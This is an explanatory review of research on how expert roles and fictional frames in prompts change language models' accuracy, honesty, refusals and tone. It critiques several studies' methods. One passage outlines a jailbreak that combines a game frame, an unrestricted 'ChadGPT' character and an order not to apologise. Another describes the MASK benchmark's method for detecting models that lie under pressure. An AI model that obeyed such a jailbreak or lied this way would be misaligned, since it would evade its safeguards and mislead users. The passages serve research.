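# How assigned roles and fictional framing in prompts affect the accuracy and behaviour of language models

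## Role prompts, fictional frames and how their effects are measured

A role prompt is an instruction that tells a language model who it is, such as "you are a lawyer". *Principled Personas* (Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) describes a popular Reddit guide that, by June 2023, recommended the formula "Act as a", followed by a role. Developers also use role prompts. ChatGPT's default instructions included "You are a helpful assistant", according to *When "A Helpful Assistant" Is Not Really Helpful* (Zheng, Pei and colleagues, 2023). Other prompts use a fictional frame, which leaves the model's identity unchanged but asks for a scene in a novel, for example, or presents a request as an imagined case. Researchers have measured how both kinds of prompt affect the accuracy, honesty and tone of a model's answers, and how often it refuses to answer.

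### How a model turns a prompt into an answer

A language model works on tokens, which are chunks of text often only a few characters long. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, describes two stages of training. In pre-training, the model processes a very large body of text and learns to predict which token probably comes next. It writes by predicting a token, adding it to the text, and predicting again. A model with only this training might continue a question with an answer or with four more questions, since both occur on the web. Post-training then turns the text predictor into an assistant that follows instructions and refuses some requests. Some developers also train models to write out long working before they answer, and these are called reasoning models.

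After post-training, a language model still receives a conversation as one document, with markers between the speakers, and continues it by writing the assistant's next turn. A role prompt is more text in that document. Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026), in *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, express its effect as a change in the answer's distribution from P(answer | question) to P(answer | role, question). The model's parameters, which hold whatever it learned in training, stay the same. Telling the model "you are a physicist" therefore can't give it a fact that it lacks and can only change the probabilities of answers it could already give. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, treat even the ordinary assistant as a character that the model learned to simulate.

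### Where the role sits

In most conversations with a model, a role can be assigned in either the system prompt or the user's message. The system prompt is text that the developer usually places before the conversation to set how the model should behave. In an example from Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, the system prompt reads "You are a helpful coding assistant specializing in Python", and the user's message asks how to sort a list. Users rarely see the system prompt, so a model can be following a role without their knowledge. *Who Controls the Conversation?* (2026), a study of what users make of system prompts, notes that most platforms instruct their models to conceal them. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's statement of how its models should behave, gives the example of a business that presents Claude to its customers as "Aria from TechCorp".

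The system prompt and the user's message also differ in authority. In OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, every instruction has an authority level, and the higher level wins in a conflict. The evidence doesn't show that instructions generally work best in the system prompt. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) reports a test that placed a block of rules for an essay (not a role) in either the system prompt or the user's message. Moving the rules to the user's message raised Claude Haiku's compliance by 6.6 percentage points and lowered Gemini Flash's by 8.7. For Sonnet 5, the difference was not distinguishable from zero.

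Differences between scores in this field are nearly always in percentage points, which are found by subtracting one percentage from the other. A rise from 60% to 63% is 3 points, or an increase of 5% relative to the starting score.

### Six manipulations that are easy to confuse

Many papers use "persona" for anything from a job title to a full biography, and some popular prompts combine several devices. The table applies each device separately to the same request, "How do you open a door lock without the key?"

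| Manipulation | What the prompt adds |
| --- | --- |
| Expert role | "You are a locksmith." |
| Character | "You are Silas, a retired burglar who trusts nobody and boasts about his old jobs." |
| Narrator | "Answer as a page from a memoir. The narrator is a retired burglar." |
| Stated audience | "You are talking to a locksmith's apprentice." |
| Fictional frame | "Write a scene for a play in which one thief explains this to another." |
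| Hypothetical frame | "This is an imagined case: someone is locked out and has no tools." |

An expert role specifies little more than an area of competence. A character is a particular figure, real or invented, with a voice, beliefs or a history, and some of those beliefs may be false. If a model playing a medieval physician attributes fever to an excess of blood, its answer is wrong but follows the prompt. A narrator prompt asks the model to write a text in which someone else speaks. The model may write a burglar's lines, for example, without being assigned the role of the burglar.

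Zheng and colleagues tested prompts that assign the model a role, such as "You are a lawyer", separately from prompts that only describe its audience, such as "You are talking to a fireman". They also reworded each prompt to begin with "Imagine". That word alone doesn't create a hypothetical frame, because the model was still asked a real exam question.

A frame is what a prompt says about the kind of situation or text this is, apart from the request itself. A fictional frame presents the request as part of a story, script or game. A hypothetical frame presents it as an imagined case and needs no plot or speakers. Users can also supply a professional frame by saying something about themselves. Askell and colleagues discuss a user who asks about overdoses after writing "As a nurse", a claim Claude cannot check.

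Real prompts often combine these devices. Hu and colleagues reproduce a jailbreak, a prompt written to get round a model's refusals. In two sentences, it gives a direct order (not to say "I'm sorry"), sets up a fictional frame (a game) and assigns a character ("ChadGPT", who is free of all restrictions). If the model complies, nobody can tell from that prompt alone which of the three caused it to.

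### What researchers score

Accuracy is the simplest outcome to measure because the test has an answer key. The most common test in this literature is MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects, from mathematics to law. Its test portion has about 14,000 questions with four options each, so random guessing scores about 25%. Zheng and colleagues used 2,410 of these questions from 26 subjects, so one percentage point in their results is about 24 questions. They chose MMLU partly because its questions have a similar format across subjects, which makes it easier to pair a lawyer role with law questions and a doctor role with medical ones.

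GSM8K tests arithmetic reasoning with 1,319 school-level word problems. It isn't multiple choice, so a program has to find the final answer in the model's written solution. Luz de Araujo and colleagues used text patterns to extract the answer, then compared it with the answer key. This method is objective and needs few resources, but if a model playing a chatty character puts the right number in an unexpected place, the program may miss it, making a change in manner look like a loss of ability.

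Honesty is harder to measure, because a false answer may be an honest mistake. By this distinction, TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite popular misconceptions, tests accuracy, although developers have often cited it as a test of honesty. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) separates the two by comparing the model's statement under pressure (S), its answer without pressure (B, for belief) and the truth (T). The model is inaccurate when B differs from T, and it lies when S differs from B and the statement is meant to mislead.

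The researchers start with a proposition whose truth they know, such as a figure for the US poverty rate in 2020. They give the model a task in which a false statement would be convenient, such as writing a press statement. Separately, they ask about the same fact three times in neutral words, and for yes-or-no propositions they add two indirect questions to check that the model's belief is consistent. A second model extracts the position taken in each reply, and a program compares the positions. The automatic verdicts matched the researchers' own labels on 86.4% of 150 hand-labelled examples. The honesty score is one minus the share of lies. Evasive replies don't count as lies, so a model can score well by avoiding the question.

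Ren and colleagues left out obvious role-play and fiction because a model that says something false in a silly or invented setting may not be deceiving anyone. Askell and colleagues similarly distinguish sincere assertions from performative ones, which both sides know are not the speaker's own view. This is sensible, but it means that a standard honesty test is of little use for studying models in character. If a model playing a flat-earther says something false, that is not evidence that it is lying. To find out whether the model still separates true from false while in character, some researchers use a truth probe, a simple classifier that takes the model's internal activity and scores whether the model represents a statement as true.

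The refusal rate is the share of requests that the model declines. Researchers use human readers, a list of stock phrases or another model to identify refusals. Answers that apologise and then partly comply are hard to classify with any of these methods. Whether a high rate is good depends on the requests. Hu and colleagues measured refusals on collections of harmful requests, where a higher rate is better. Luz de Araujo and Roth (2024), in *Helpful assistant or fruitful facilitator?*, also counted them on ordinary test questions and questionnaires, where a refusal is usually a failure. On a mathematics test, a refusal also leaves no answer to mark and can be mistaken for an error.

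Tone and quality have no answer key, so a person or a model has to judge them. The usual test is MT-Bench, which *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) introduced. It has 80 questions with follow-ups, ten in each of eight categories that include writing, role-play, mathematics and coding. GPT-4 commonly grades each turn from 1 to 10 and researchers average the grades, as described in *GATEAU* (2024), a paper on training models for long texts. In Chatbot Arena, from the same 2023 paper, a visitor puts a question to two anonymous models and votes for the better reply.

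Model judges agree with human preferences about 80% of the time, close to the rate at which people agree with each other. *Beyond Single-Turn* (2025), a survey of research on longer conversations, also lists persistent biases in these judges, including one towards certain formats. A role that makes the model add headings and adopt a brisk professional tone could therefore raise an answer's score without improving its content. Small changes in one category may also be unreliable, because each category average is based on ten questions.

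### What a sound comparison needs

The basic measure of a role's effect is the model's score with the role minus its score on the same questions without the role (the baseline). Luz de Araujo and colleagues reviewed 21 papers that used personas to improve performance and found that several had no such baseline. Fifteen of the 21 tested only OpenAI models, so their results provide little evidence about other developers' models.

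Comparing a role prompt with a no-role baseline is not enough to show why the score changed, though. In a hypothetical case, a model scores 70% on a physics test with no role and 73% as "an expert in physics". The 3-point gain might come from the assigned expertise, but it might also have a more mundane cause.

Prompt sensitivity is change in a model's answers caused by wording that should not matter. Luz de Araujo and Roth measured it by having GPT-4 write 29 paraphrases of a neutral role, "helpful assistant", and running all thirty versions as roles. If the thirty versions produced scores from 69% to 74%, a physicist role's score of 73% would be unremarkable.

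Another possibility is that any role would have helped, which can be tested by assigning a mismatched role. If the model also reached 73% on the physics test when cast as a historian, knowledge of physics would be a poor explanation of the gain. For mathematics problems, Luz de Araujo and colleagues also cast the model as an expert in health, history, law, philosophy or psychology, and they tried details irrelevant to any task, such as "Your name is Gustavo" or a favourite colour.

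A detailed role can add a paragraph to the prompt, and that much extra text may change the answers whatever it contains. Hu and colleagues wrote their roles at three lengths and compared each expert role with a random one, which should hold the amount of text roughly steady. A stricter control would be a passage of equal length with no role in it.

The role and its controls also have to go in the same place in the prompt, because placement can matter a lot. Luz de Araujo and Roth used the system prompt for models that had one and the top of the user's message for those that did not. This is fair for comparisons within a model, but comparisons between their models mix two placements. Both of the Luz de Araujo studies made the model choose its most probable token at every step, which removes randomness from each answer. The results are still subject to sampling error, the chance that another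 set of questions would have given another result.

### Three views on expert roles

The first view is that an expert role makes a model's answers more accurate. Developers long supported this view, and Anthropic's earlier guide, *System prompts*, said that roles improve accuracy in legal analysis and financial modelling. The company's current guide says only that a role focuses behaviour and tone. Zheng and colleagues hold the second view, that expert roles make no reliable difference to accuracy and that nobody can predict which role will help with which question. Hu and colleagues hold the third, that roles improve the manner and caution of a model's answers but make them less factually accurate. The dispute is partly about whether a role affects factual recall and style in the same way. It is also about whether the match between role and question matters or only the added words, and how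 far a result from one model applies to another with different post-training.

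## The view that an expert role draws out a more accurate answer

The best argument for expert roles is based on how models learn. Their training text has many authors, some well informed and some not, and knowing something about the author makes the next word easier to predict. If a model has learned to infer who is writing, a prompt that names a physicist as the speaker should shift its answer towards what physicists tend to write.

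### Predicting a speaker

Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, gave an early GPT-3 model the start of a story in which Pat watches a bowling ball and a leaf fall in a vacuum chamber. When the prompt called Pat a physicist, the model had Pat predict that both would fall at the same rate. When the prompt said that Pat had never seen the demonstration, the model had Pat predict that the ball would land first, then added that this was wrong and explained why. The correct physics was available to the model in both cases, but Pat's prediction depended on how the prompt described Pat.

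Andreas also built an artificial encyclopedia in which the authors' beliefs were known exactly. It had 10,000 short articles, each a list of ten statements by a single author. Some authors believed one set of statements, some believed another, and some believed both sets, including the statements that contradicted each other. Nothing in the articles identified the author. Andreas trained a small network to predict this text. A simple classifier could then tell the type of author from the network's internal activity halfway through an article, with 98% accuracy. Setting the network's starting state to the average for one type of author made it write that type of author's statements 89% of the time.

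Marks and colleagues apply the same idea to modern assistants, and credit it to Andreas, Shanahan and colleagues, the pseudonymous writer janus, and others. In their account, post-training refines one simulated character, the assistant, by reinforcing its accurate answers and discouraging its inaccurate ones. Even without an assigned role, the model therefore answers as a character much better informed than a typical author on the web, which limits how much an expert role can add.

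### How much a role could add

The argument can be written as a sum over the kinds of speaker that the model might be predicting:

P(correct | question, role) = Σ P(speaker | question, role) × P(correct | speaker, question)

The model's chance of answering correctly is a sum over the kinds of speaker it might be predicting. Each kind contributes the probability that the model is predicting that kind of speaker, multiplied by the probability that such a speaker would be right. A role prompt changes only the first probability.

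Suppose careful speakers are right 90% of the time and careless speakers 50%. (The numbers are invented.) If the model gives each kind a weight of 0.5, its accuracy is 0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 50% = 70%. A role that raises the weight of careful speakers to 0.8 raises accuracy to 82%.

Now suppose post-training has already raised the careful share to 0.95. The model scores 88% without a role. A role that raises the share to 0.98 brings the score to 89.2%, a gain of 1.2 points, or three questions on a test of 250. Even a perfect role could add only 2 points, because careful speakers are still wrong a tenth of the time. A role could lower the score by much more, since cutting the careful share to 0.5 would reduce it by 18 points.

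The sum describes a model that draws its answers at random in proportion to their probabilities. In many experiments, researchers instead make the model choose its most probable token at every step, so a role matters only if it changes which answer is most probable. Suppose a question has two options and involves a popular misconception, and careful speakers answer it correctly 90% of the time but careless speakers only 20%. The right answer becomes the more probable one once careful speakers have a share of about 0.43. Raising their share from 0.3 to 0.6 therefore corrects the model's answer, but raising it from 0.5 to 0.8 leaves the answer unchanged. A role can thus have no effect on most questions and still correct a few.

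### Early evidence

One of the first favourable results came from TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions. As Andreas reports, Lin and colleagues told a model that the answers came from a Professor Smith, who had thought about them carefully. The share of truthful answers rose from roughly 38% to 58%. With a prompt full of conspiracy theories, it fell below 20%. Both effects are large and in the directions expected on this view. But the Professor Smith prompt also contained sample questions with truthful answers, so the increase can't be attributed to the role alone.

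Salewski, Alaniz and colleagues (2023), in *In-Context Impersonation Reveals Large Language Models' Strengths and Biases*, tested expertise more directly by putting MMLU questions to Vicuna-13B, a small open model, in the form "If you were a {persona}, which answer would you choose?" For a question on high-school computer science, the persona could be an expert in that subject, in another technical subject or in something unrelated. They scored whichever letter from A to D the model gave the highest probability, so an oddly formatted reply couldn't affect the result. The model answered more accurately as an expert in the question's subject than as an expert in another field.

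This shows that roles can change accuracy, but the gap could arise because the wrong role lowers it. Another of their experiments makes that plausible. The model pretended to be a person of a given age while repeatedly choosing between two options with unknown rewards. Its average reward rose with the pretended age up to 20, then showed no significant change up to 60. The model's worse performance as a two-year-old fits Andreas's view that models simulate speakers, but it is not evidence that a more expert speaker would outperform the default.

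The most optimistic claim came from Xu, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *ExpertPrompting*. They had GPT-3.5 write a detailed description of a suitable expert for each instruction and then answer with that description in the prompt. GPT-4 compared 500 of these answers with ordinary ones and rated the expert version better 48.5% of the time and the ordinary version better 23% of the time.

Reading this as a gain in accuracy has two problems. First, the expert answers were longer, averaging 138 words against 108, and GPT-4 was judging general quality without an answer key. Second, the expert descriptions could contain much of the answer. For an instruction to describe the structure of an atom, the "physicist" description was closer to an outline of the reply than a job title, as it mentioned a central nucleus of protons and neutrons with electrons orbiting in shells.

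*A Looming Replication Crisis in Evaluating Behavior in Language Models?* (2024) reports a test of the same technique on reasoning questions with known answers. Accuracy improved by an average of 1%, with a p-value of .21, so chance could easily account for the difference.

### The role as a trigger for working

Kong, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Better Zero-Shot Reasoning with Role-Play Prompting*, produced the best-known gains on tests with an answer key, using a June 2023 version of ChatGPT. They first gave the model a role, such as an excellent maths teacher with the user as a student, and sampled several replies in which it accepted the role. They then placed the instruction and the most immersive reply before every test question, so that each question followed what looked like the model's own acceptance of the role.

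They tested the role prompt on twelve reasoning benchmarks. It beat the baseline on ten and scored slightly lower on the other two, where the baseline was already above 97%. The table gives six of the results, along with those for the popular instruction "Let's think step by step", which assigns no role.

| Benchmark | No role (%) | "Let's think step by step" (%) | Two-stage role prompt (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
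| Last Letter | 23.8 | 53.2 | 84.2 |
| Coin Flip | 55.2 | 98.8 | 89.4 |
| Shuffled Objects | 38.7 | 73.5 | 67.7 |
| AQuA | 53.5 | 53.9 | 63.8 |
| SVAMP | 75.3 | 76.3 | 83.8 |
| GSM8K | 76.0 | 79.6 | 78.2 |

In the Last Letter task, the model has to join the last letters of several words, so that "Williams Reza Ashton Lillian" becomes "sann". ChatGPT tended to answer at once and get it wrong when it had no role, but it went through the words one by one when given the teacher role. Kong and colleagues conclude that the role implicitly triggers step-by-step reasoning.

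Their results fit that explanation well. The average gain from the role was 41 points on Last Letter, Coin Flip and Shuffled Objects, where ChatGPT did not write out its working unless something prompted it to, and about 3 points on the other nine benchmarks, where it already wrote out its working. For two of those three tasks, the role also wasn't an expert in any ordinary sense. The model was the coin in Coin Flip and "a recorder" of the game in Shuffled Objects.

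If a role helps because it leads the model to write out its working, that is still consistent with the idea that the model predicts a speaker, since a teacher's explanation usually includes the steps. But expertise would then matter less, and asking directly for the working should give much of the same benefit. On Coin Flip, Shuffled Objects and GSM8K, the direct request did better than the role.

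The result on AQuA, a test of algebra problems with five options each, is harder to explain this way, because asking for steps barely helped there and the role added 10.3 points. The test has only 254 questions, so that gain is 26 questions. Kong and colleagues compared four versions of the teacher prompt on AQuA, and the 10.3-point gain came from the best one, which scored 63.8%. The plainest version, which just told the model that it was a maths teacher and asked it to answer, scored 57.1%, a gain of 3.6 points, or nine questions. That version is the closest to how people normally use role prompts.

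Other roles helped on AQuA too. ChatGPT scored 59.8% as both a police officer and a farmer, one correct answer fewer than as a mathematician. The roles that lowered its score were a careless student (51.6%) and a "math rookie" (45.3%), whose prompts explicitly described them as making mistakes.

Kong and colleagues tested whether the extra text alone explained the improvement. On Last Letter, accuracy was 60.8% with the role instruction and no reply, between 69.4% and 75.6% with bland replies of various lengths, and 84.2% with the chosen reply, which was shorter than any of the bland ones. They attributed the difference to deeper immersion in the role. But the chosen reply also restated the task of joining last letters, which the bland ones did not, so clearer instructions could explain the difference equally well.

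### A larger test with newer models

Khan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Evaluation of Role-Enhanced Zero-Shot Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, tested expert roles on 20 models, five from OpenAI and the rest open models with between 2 and 14 billion parameters. The seven benchmarks covered mathematics, common sense, reading and trivia. The eight roles were mathematician, physicist, physician, scientist, literacy specialist, engineer, software developer and polymath. They placed the role text before the question, after it, or split around it.

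Testing every combination on every model would have been expensive, so the researchers prompted each open model 100 times to pick which of the eight roles suited a benchmark, then tested the two most frequent picks. In a second version, the model could generate its own role. The prompt also told the model to use its expert knowledge to "think step-by-step before answering", so the main results come from combining a role with a request for step-by-step reasoning.

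The largest gain was 44 points, for the open model Gemma3-12b on AQuA. Khan and colleagues report that their prompts beat the better of two baselines (the question alone and the question with "Let's think step by step") in about two-thirds of cases.

The two-thirds success rate is no evidence that the roles helped, because the main results show only the best combination of role and position for each model and benchmark. An open model typically had two roles in three positions, which gave six role prompts and two baselines. If all eight prompts were equally good and only chance separated them, a role prompt would come first 75% of the time.

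On GSM8K, four of the five OpenAI models did slightly worse with their best role than with their better baseline, by between 0.6 and 1.4 points. The speaker argument predicts small differences like these for models that already answer as a careful speaker by default. The differences are also small enough to be noise, and Khan and colleagues did not test individual comparisons for significance.

### Does answer extraction explain the 44-point gain?

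On AQuA, a set of algebra problems where random guessing would score 20%, Gemma3-12b scored 20.87% with the bare question, 23.23% when asked to think step by step, and 67.32% when given the role of a software developer. Taken at face value, these results show that a one-line role took the model from guessing to competence at algebra.

That is hard to believe, because the same model scored 86.2% on GSM8K without a role. Khan and colleagues also tested it on MATH, a set of competition problems, and this time the prompt specified the answer format. Gemma3-12b scored 86.1% on the algebra problems without a role and 86.6% with one. On number theory, the role prompt lowered its score from 65.7% to 58.3%. So the model could do algebra without a role, and the role's large benefit disappeared once the prompt specified the format.

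The scoring method gives a likely reason. A program searched each reply for an answer, and for multiple-choice questions it looked for the first letter that could be an option. Such a program can pick up a letter from the working, such as an option the model considers and then rejects. A role that changes how the model lays out its reply could therefore raise the score without improving the answer.

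The effect of the role's position supports the same conclusion. As a "mathematics educator", Gemma3-12b scored 58.66% on AQuA when the role followed the question and 23.23% when the text was split around it. Splitting a sentence seems unlikely to remove a model's knowledge of algebra, but it could easily change the form of the reply.

Extraction probably explains most of the jump, but perhaps not all of it. In an example from Khan and colleagues, Gemma3-12b's two answers without a role are legible but wrong, and its answers with a role are right. They did not analyse the errors in detail, so it is unclear how many were extraction failures and how many were wrong answers.

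The same problem affects their finding that unsuitable roles do harm. They cast six models as a poet, a comedian and a politician, and all but three of the 54 scores fell. Some fell too far for worse reasoning alone to explain. Gemma2-9b scored 3.94% on AQuA as a poet, whereas picking letters at random would have scored about 20%. It must usually have failed to give an answer that the program could recognise, perhaps because it was writing verse. That matters to a user who needs an answer, but it doesn't show that the model had become worse at algebra.

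### Separating the role from the request for working

The main results also include large losses, mostly on OpenBookQA, a test of common sense and elementary science. The best role prompt beat both baselines on that test for only six of the 20 models. Khan and colleagues' main results show Phi4-14b falling from 73.2% to 40.0%, although their detailed results include a score of 52.6% for the polymath role. The same role scored 6.8% when it came before the question, again far below chance.

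The role may not have caused these losses. Gemma3-12b's score on OpenBookQA dropped from 85.4% to 32.8% when it was told to think step by step and given no role. Khan and colleagues suspect that this wording caused the losses. They also ran a smaller experiment that allows a check, in which they gave six models a role without asking for steps. The table shows each model's score with the bare question and then with the role.

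| Model | AQuA (%) | OpenBookQA (%) | TriviaQA (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 76.0 → 79.5 | 87.4 → 84.4 | 73.9 → 76.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 67.3 → 79.9 | 92.6 → 87.2 | 77.7 → 78.5 |
| Gemma2-9b | 54.7 → 54.7 | 88.6 → 88.8 | 69.7 → 70.7 |
| Granite3.2-8b | 53.5 → 56.7 | 66.8 → 65.2 | 68.6 → 70.5 |
| Llama3.2-3b | 55.9 → 54.7 | 30.2 → 49.8 | 61.6 → 66.1 |
| Qwen2.5-3b | 61.8 → 60.6 | 68.6 → 54.8 | 50.3 → 52.1 |

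Gemma2-9b is the clearest case. It scored 36.8% on OpenBookQA when the prompt included both a role and a request for steps, but the role alone left its score almost unchanged. The role alone did not reliably improve the other OpenBookQA results either, which ranged from a gain of nearly 20 points to a loss of nearly 14.

The TriviaQA results are the study's best support for this view. All six models improved, by between 0.8 and 4.5 points, and the answers are names and short phrases, so there are no option letters to misread. The gains are modest and probably slightly inflated, because Khan and colleagues chose each model's role and position based on how well they did on the same questions. Still, a consistent gain of about 2 points is roughly what one would expect if a role made a well-trained model answer slightly more like better-informed speakers.

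Khan and colleagues also tried replacing the word "expert" in their prompts. "Amateur" lowered all 18 scores, but "top", which means nearly the same as "expert", lowered 16 of the 18. They had started from the best-scoring prompt in each case, and when a prompt's high score is partly due to luck, almost any change will make it look worse. The lower scores with "amateur" are therefore not strong evidence that the stated level of expertise matters. The average fall was larger for "amateur" than for "top", though, so the word's meaning may also have some effect.

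### Reasoning models and developers' advice

Khan and colleagues did not study reasoning models, which are slower and write out long working. They argue that a role is a cheap alternative for people who can't afford such models, and say that the effect of roles on reasoning models remains unexplored. The most recent OpenAI models in their study date from April 2025.

If roles helped ChatGPT by prompting it to write out its working, as Kong and colleagues suggest, a reasoning model has less to gain because it does this anyway. The 60-point improvement on Last Letter dates from a time when a model could fail at a simple task by answering too quickly. A role might still help a reasoning model recall the right facts, but none of these experiments tested that.

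*A Looming Replication Crisis* notes that by 2024 the documentation for language models was recommending expert roles to improve accuracy. Anthropic's current guide no longer claims that roles have this effect, so a developer who follows it and assigns a coding role has no assurance that the code will contain fewer mistakes.

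## The view that expert roles make no reliable difference to accuracy

Sceptics accept that a role can change a model's answer, but they argue that the changes go both ways and mostly cancel out, so "you are a physicist" is about as likely to spoil a right answer as to correct a wrong one. They add that nobody can tell in advance which questions a role will help with. If both claims hold, roles can improve many individual answers but can't be used to raise accuracy overall.

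### 162 roles against no role

The main evidence comes from Zheng and colleagues, who published the final version of their study in November 2024. They compiled 162 roles from daily life, of which 112 were occupations (including AI roles such as "chatbot") and 50 were relationships (such as mother, classmate and boss). They put each role into four wordings, two that assigned it to the model and two that assigned it to the person the model was talking to. With 2,410 MMLU questions, this produced more than 1.5 million answers per model.

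The study used nine open models from four families (FLAN-T5, Llama 3, Mistral and Qwen2.5). The main results came from six of them. The other three were extra sizes of Qwen2.5, and with these the study found that larger models were no more sensitive to roles than smaller ones.

To compare the roles, the researchers fitted a mixed-effects regression, which in outline is:

accuracy = a + b(role) + u(model) + error

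Here, a is the accuracy with no role, b(role) is how much a role adds or subtracts, and u(model) accounts for some models being better than others overall. An expert role that helped across models would have a b(role) clearly above zero. None of the 162 roles did, and some had a b(role) below zero.

In separate analyses of each model, most roles had no detectable effect. More roles lowered accuracy in Llama-3-70B than in the other models, while no role had a detectable effect on either of the two main Qwen models. These analyses could have missed a small gain, but were unlikely to miss a general gain of several points.

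Matching the role to the subject raised accuracy by 0.4 percentage points, or about ten questions in 2,410. Like the result from Salewski and colleagues, this is a comparison with mismatched roles, not with no role. Both studies found that matching helps, but the larger one suggests that the effect is too small to matter much.

The researchers also looked for properties that would explain why some roles did better than others. The best predictor was how similar the role prompt was in meaning to the question, but its correlation with accuracy was inconsistent, at 0.39 for Qwen2.5-7B and almost zero for Qwen2.5-72B.

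The prompts for Llama, Mistral and Qwen told the model to reply with only the option number, which limits what the result can show. If a role helps mainly by getting a model to write out its working, as Kong and colleagues concluded from their tests on ChatGPT, these prompts prevented the role from helping in that way.

### Searching for the right role

Even if no single role helps on every question, a system could still gain accuracy by choosing a different role for each question. Zheng and colleagues tested this with the largest model from each family. They used 70% of the questions to train their methods for selecting roles, 10% to tune them and 20% to test them.

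One method picked the role most similar in meaning to the question. Another used a small language model to identify the question's subject, with 78.1% accuracy, and then picked the role from that field that had performed best on the training questions. A third trained a small model to predict which of the 162 roles would produce a right answer.

Most of these methods did only marginally better than picking a role at random, and on Qwen2.5-72B they did worse, even though the direct predictor had a promising F1 score of 0.77 on that model (F1 measures how well predictions match the truth, and 1 is perfect). This mismatch probably arose because Qwen gave the same answer under nearly every role. A predictor can then score well by recognising easy questions, which doesn't help it choose a role.

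The researchers also calculated an upper limit by using whichever role turned out best on each question, which raised accuracy well above the no-role baseline. They concluded that each question has roles that lead to the right answer, and that the difficulty is finding them. This doesn't follow, because the same rise would appear if the roles did nothing useful.

### Why choosing with hindsight inflates a score

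In a hypothetical test of 100 questions, a model always gets 60 right and 20 wrong. On each of the other 20, any change of wording gives it a new 50% chance of being right. Its average score is 70%, whatever role the prompt assigns.

Now try several roles and count a question as correct if any of them got it right. With k roles, the expected score is:

60 + 20 × (1 − 0.5^k)

Accuracy reaches 79.4% with five roles and almost 80% with 162. The extra 10 points come from giving the model many attempts at the questions it answers inconsistently and using the answer key to keep the correct answers, not from anything the roles taught it. In practice, accuracy would rise more slowly as roles are added, because similar prompts tend to produce similar answers.

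Repeating an identical prompt can have the same effect. In *Scientific Agents*, Kassis (2026) ran 280 science questions three times on Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash with the same system prompt. The model answered 11.1% of the questions correctly in some runs and incorrectly in others. It got each of these right once or twice in three attempts, so keeping the best attempt at every question would raise the average score by between 3.7 and 7.4 points, a larger gain than most studies report for expert roles.

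*A Systematic Analysis of the Impact of Persona Steering on LLM Capabilities* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) has the same flaw. The researchers gave Llama-3-8B personality traits, such as high or low extraversion, by adjusting its internal activity instead of its prompt. For each test question, they found the most similar earlier question and took every trait setting that had solved it. They counted a success if at least one of those settings solved the test question, then compared the success rate with that of a single setting used for every question.

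On MuSR, a reasoning test, this gave 78.7%, compared with 54.1%. But up to ten attempts should do better than one even if the settings are arbitrary, and a user without the answer key would still have to decide which answer to believe.

Researchers can estimate the inflation by choosing on one set of answers and scoring on another. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) applies this check to a different choice, how many sampled answers to take a vote over. Picking the best number for each problem with hindsight appeared to add 14 points for one model and 17 for another. Choosing on half the samples and scoring on the other half lowered this best-case accuracy by 2.2 and 2.6 points, and a further check estimated the overstatement at 4 to 5 points.

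Most of the gain survived in that case, so a hindsight ceiling can reflect a real effect. Researchers could test whether the ceiling for roles does by comparing the best of 162 roles with the best of 162 rewordings of a neutral prompt. Zheng and colleagues did not make this comparison, so their failed attempts to predict the best role are better evidence about the value of choosing a role than the ceiling is.

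### How the study's conclusion reversed

The first version of the study, released in November 2023 under a different title, was more encouraging about roles. The Decoder's *Gender neutral and male roles can improve LLM performance* described tests of three models (Flan-T5, LLaMA2 and OPT-instruct) on 2,457 questions, and reported that interpersonal roles such as "friend" consistently improved performance. The best roles included "mentor", "partner", "chatbot" and "AI language model", although the best for Flan-T5 was "police".

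By January 2024, the researchers already doubted that expert roles helped. David Jurgens told The Markup that month that choosing a role from the question's own field had brought no benefit. They had also tried and failed to predict the right role for each question.

For the final version, the team kept Flan-T5, replaced the other two models with newer ones and compared every role with the no-role baseline in the regression. Interpersonal roles no longer had an advantage over no role. Gender-neutral roles still did slightly better than gendered ones, and prompts that described the audience still did slightly better than prompts that assigned a role. "Chatbot" and "AI language model" had been among the best roles, but AI roles as a group now did worse than those from work and school. Matching the role to the subject had shown no benefit before, but now gave the 0.4-point gain described above.

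The models, questions and analysis all changed between versions, so it is unclear which caused the reversal. Whatever the cause, a ranking of roles that changes this much is a poor guide to choosing a role for a new model.

In October 2026, Khan and colleagues still cited the first version for the claim that roles such as "friend" or "teacher" outperform "helpful assistant". They also cited the final version, as if it were a separate study.

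### Detailed profiles on a newer model

Zheng and colleagues used short roles and models that are now old. A defender of expert roles could reasonably object that "you are a chemist" gives a model little information, and that a current model might make better use of a detailed description. Kassis tested both possibilities.

The tests used 100 of the 503 profession profiles in Scientific Agents, a public collection. A typical profile has about 2,500 words. It opens with a sentence such as "You are an experienced bioinformatician" and then explains how someone in that profession frames problems, chooses tools and checks results. Kassis works for K-Dense, which made the collection, so a bias towards finding no benefit is unlikely to explain the unfavourable results.

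Gemini 3.8 Flash answered 4,488 questions from nine science tests under five system prompts. One was a full expert profile from the relevant field, and the other four were controls. The baseline was "You are a helpful assistant", which is itself a role, though not an expert one. The other controls were the expert profile's opening sentence alone, a general guide to scientific rigour with no field-specific content, and a full profile from an unrelated field, such as a power-systems engineer's in place of a materials scientist's. The table shows accuracy in percent, with a simple average at the bottom.

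| Test | Helpful assistant | One-sentence role | General guide | Unrelated profile | Matched profile |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SuperGPQA (graduate subjects) | 71.4 | 71.7 | 72.7 | 72.2 | 72.2 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (science) | 42.1 | 43.9 | 44.2 | 42.9 | 41.3 |
| MedXpertQA (medicine) | 66.8 | 65.2 | 67.5 | 65.8 | 64.5 |
| ChemBench (chemistry) | 93.0 | 92.8 | 92.0 | 93.6 | 92.2 |
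| SciKnowEval (four sciences) | 86.1 | 85.0 | 84.7 | 85.0 | 85.4 |
| ClimaQA (climate) | 82.4 | 81.2 | 81.2 | 82.6 | 83.3 |
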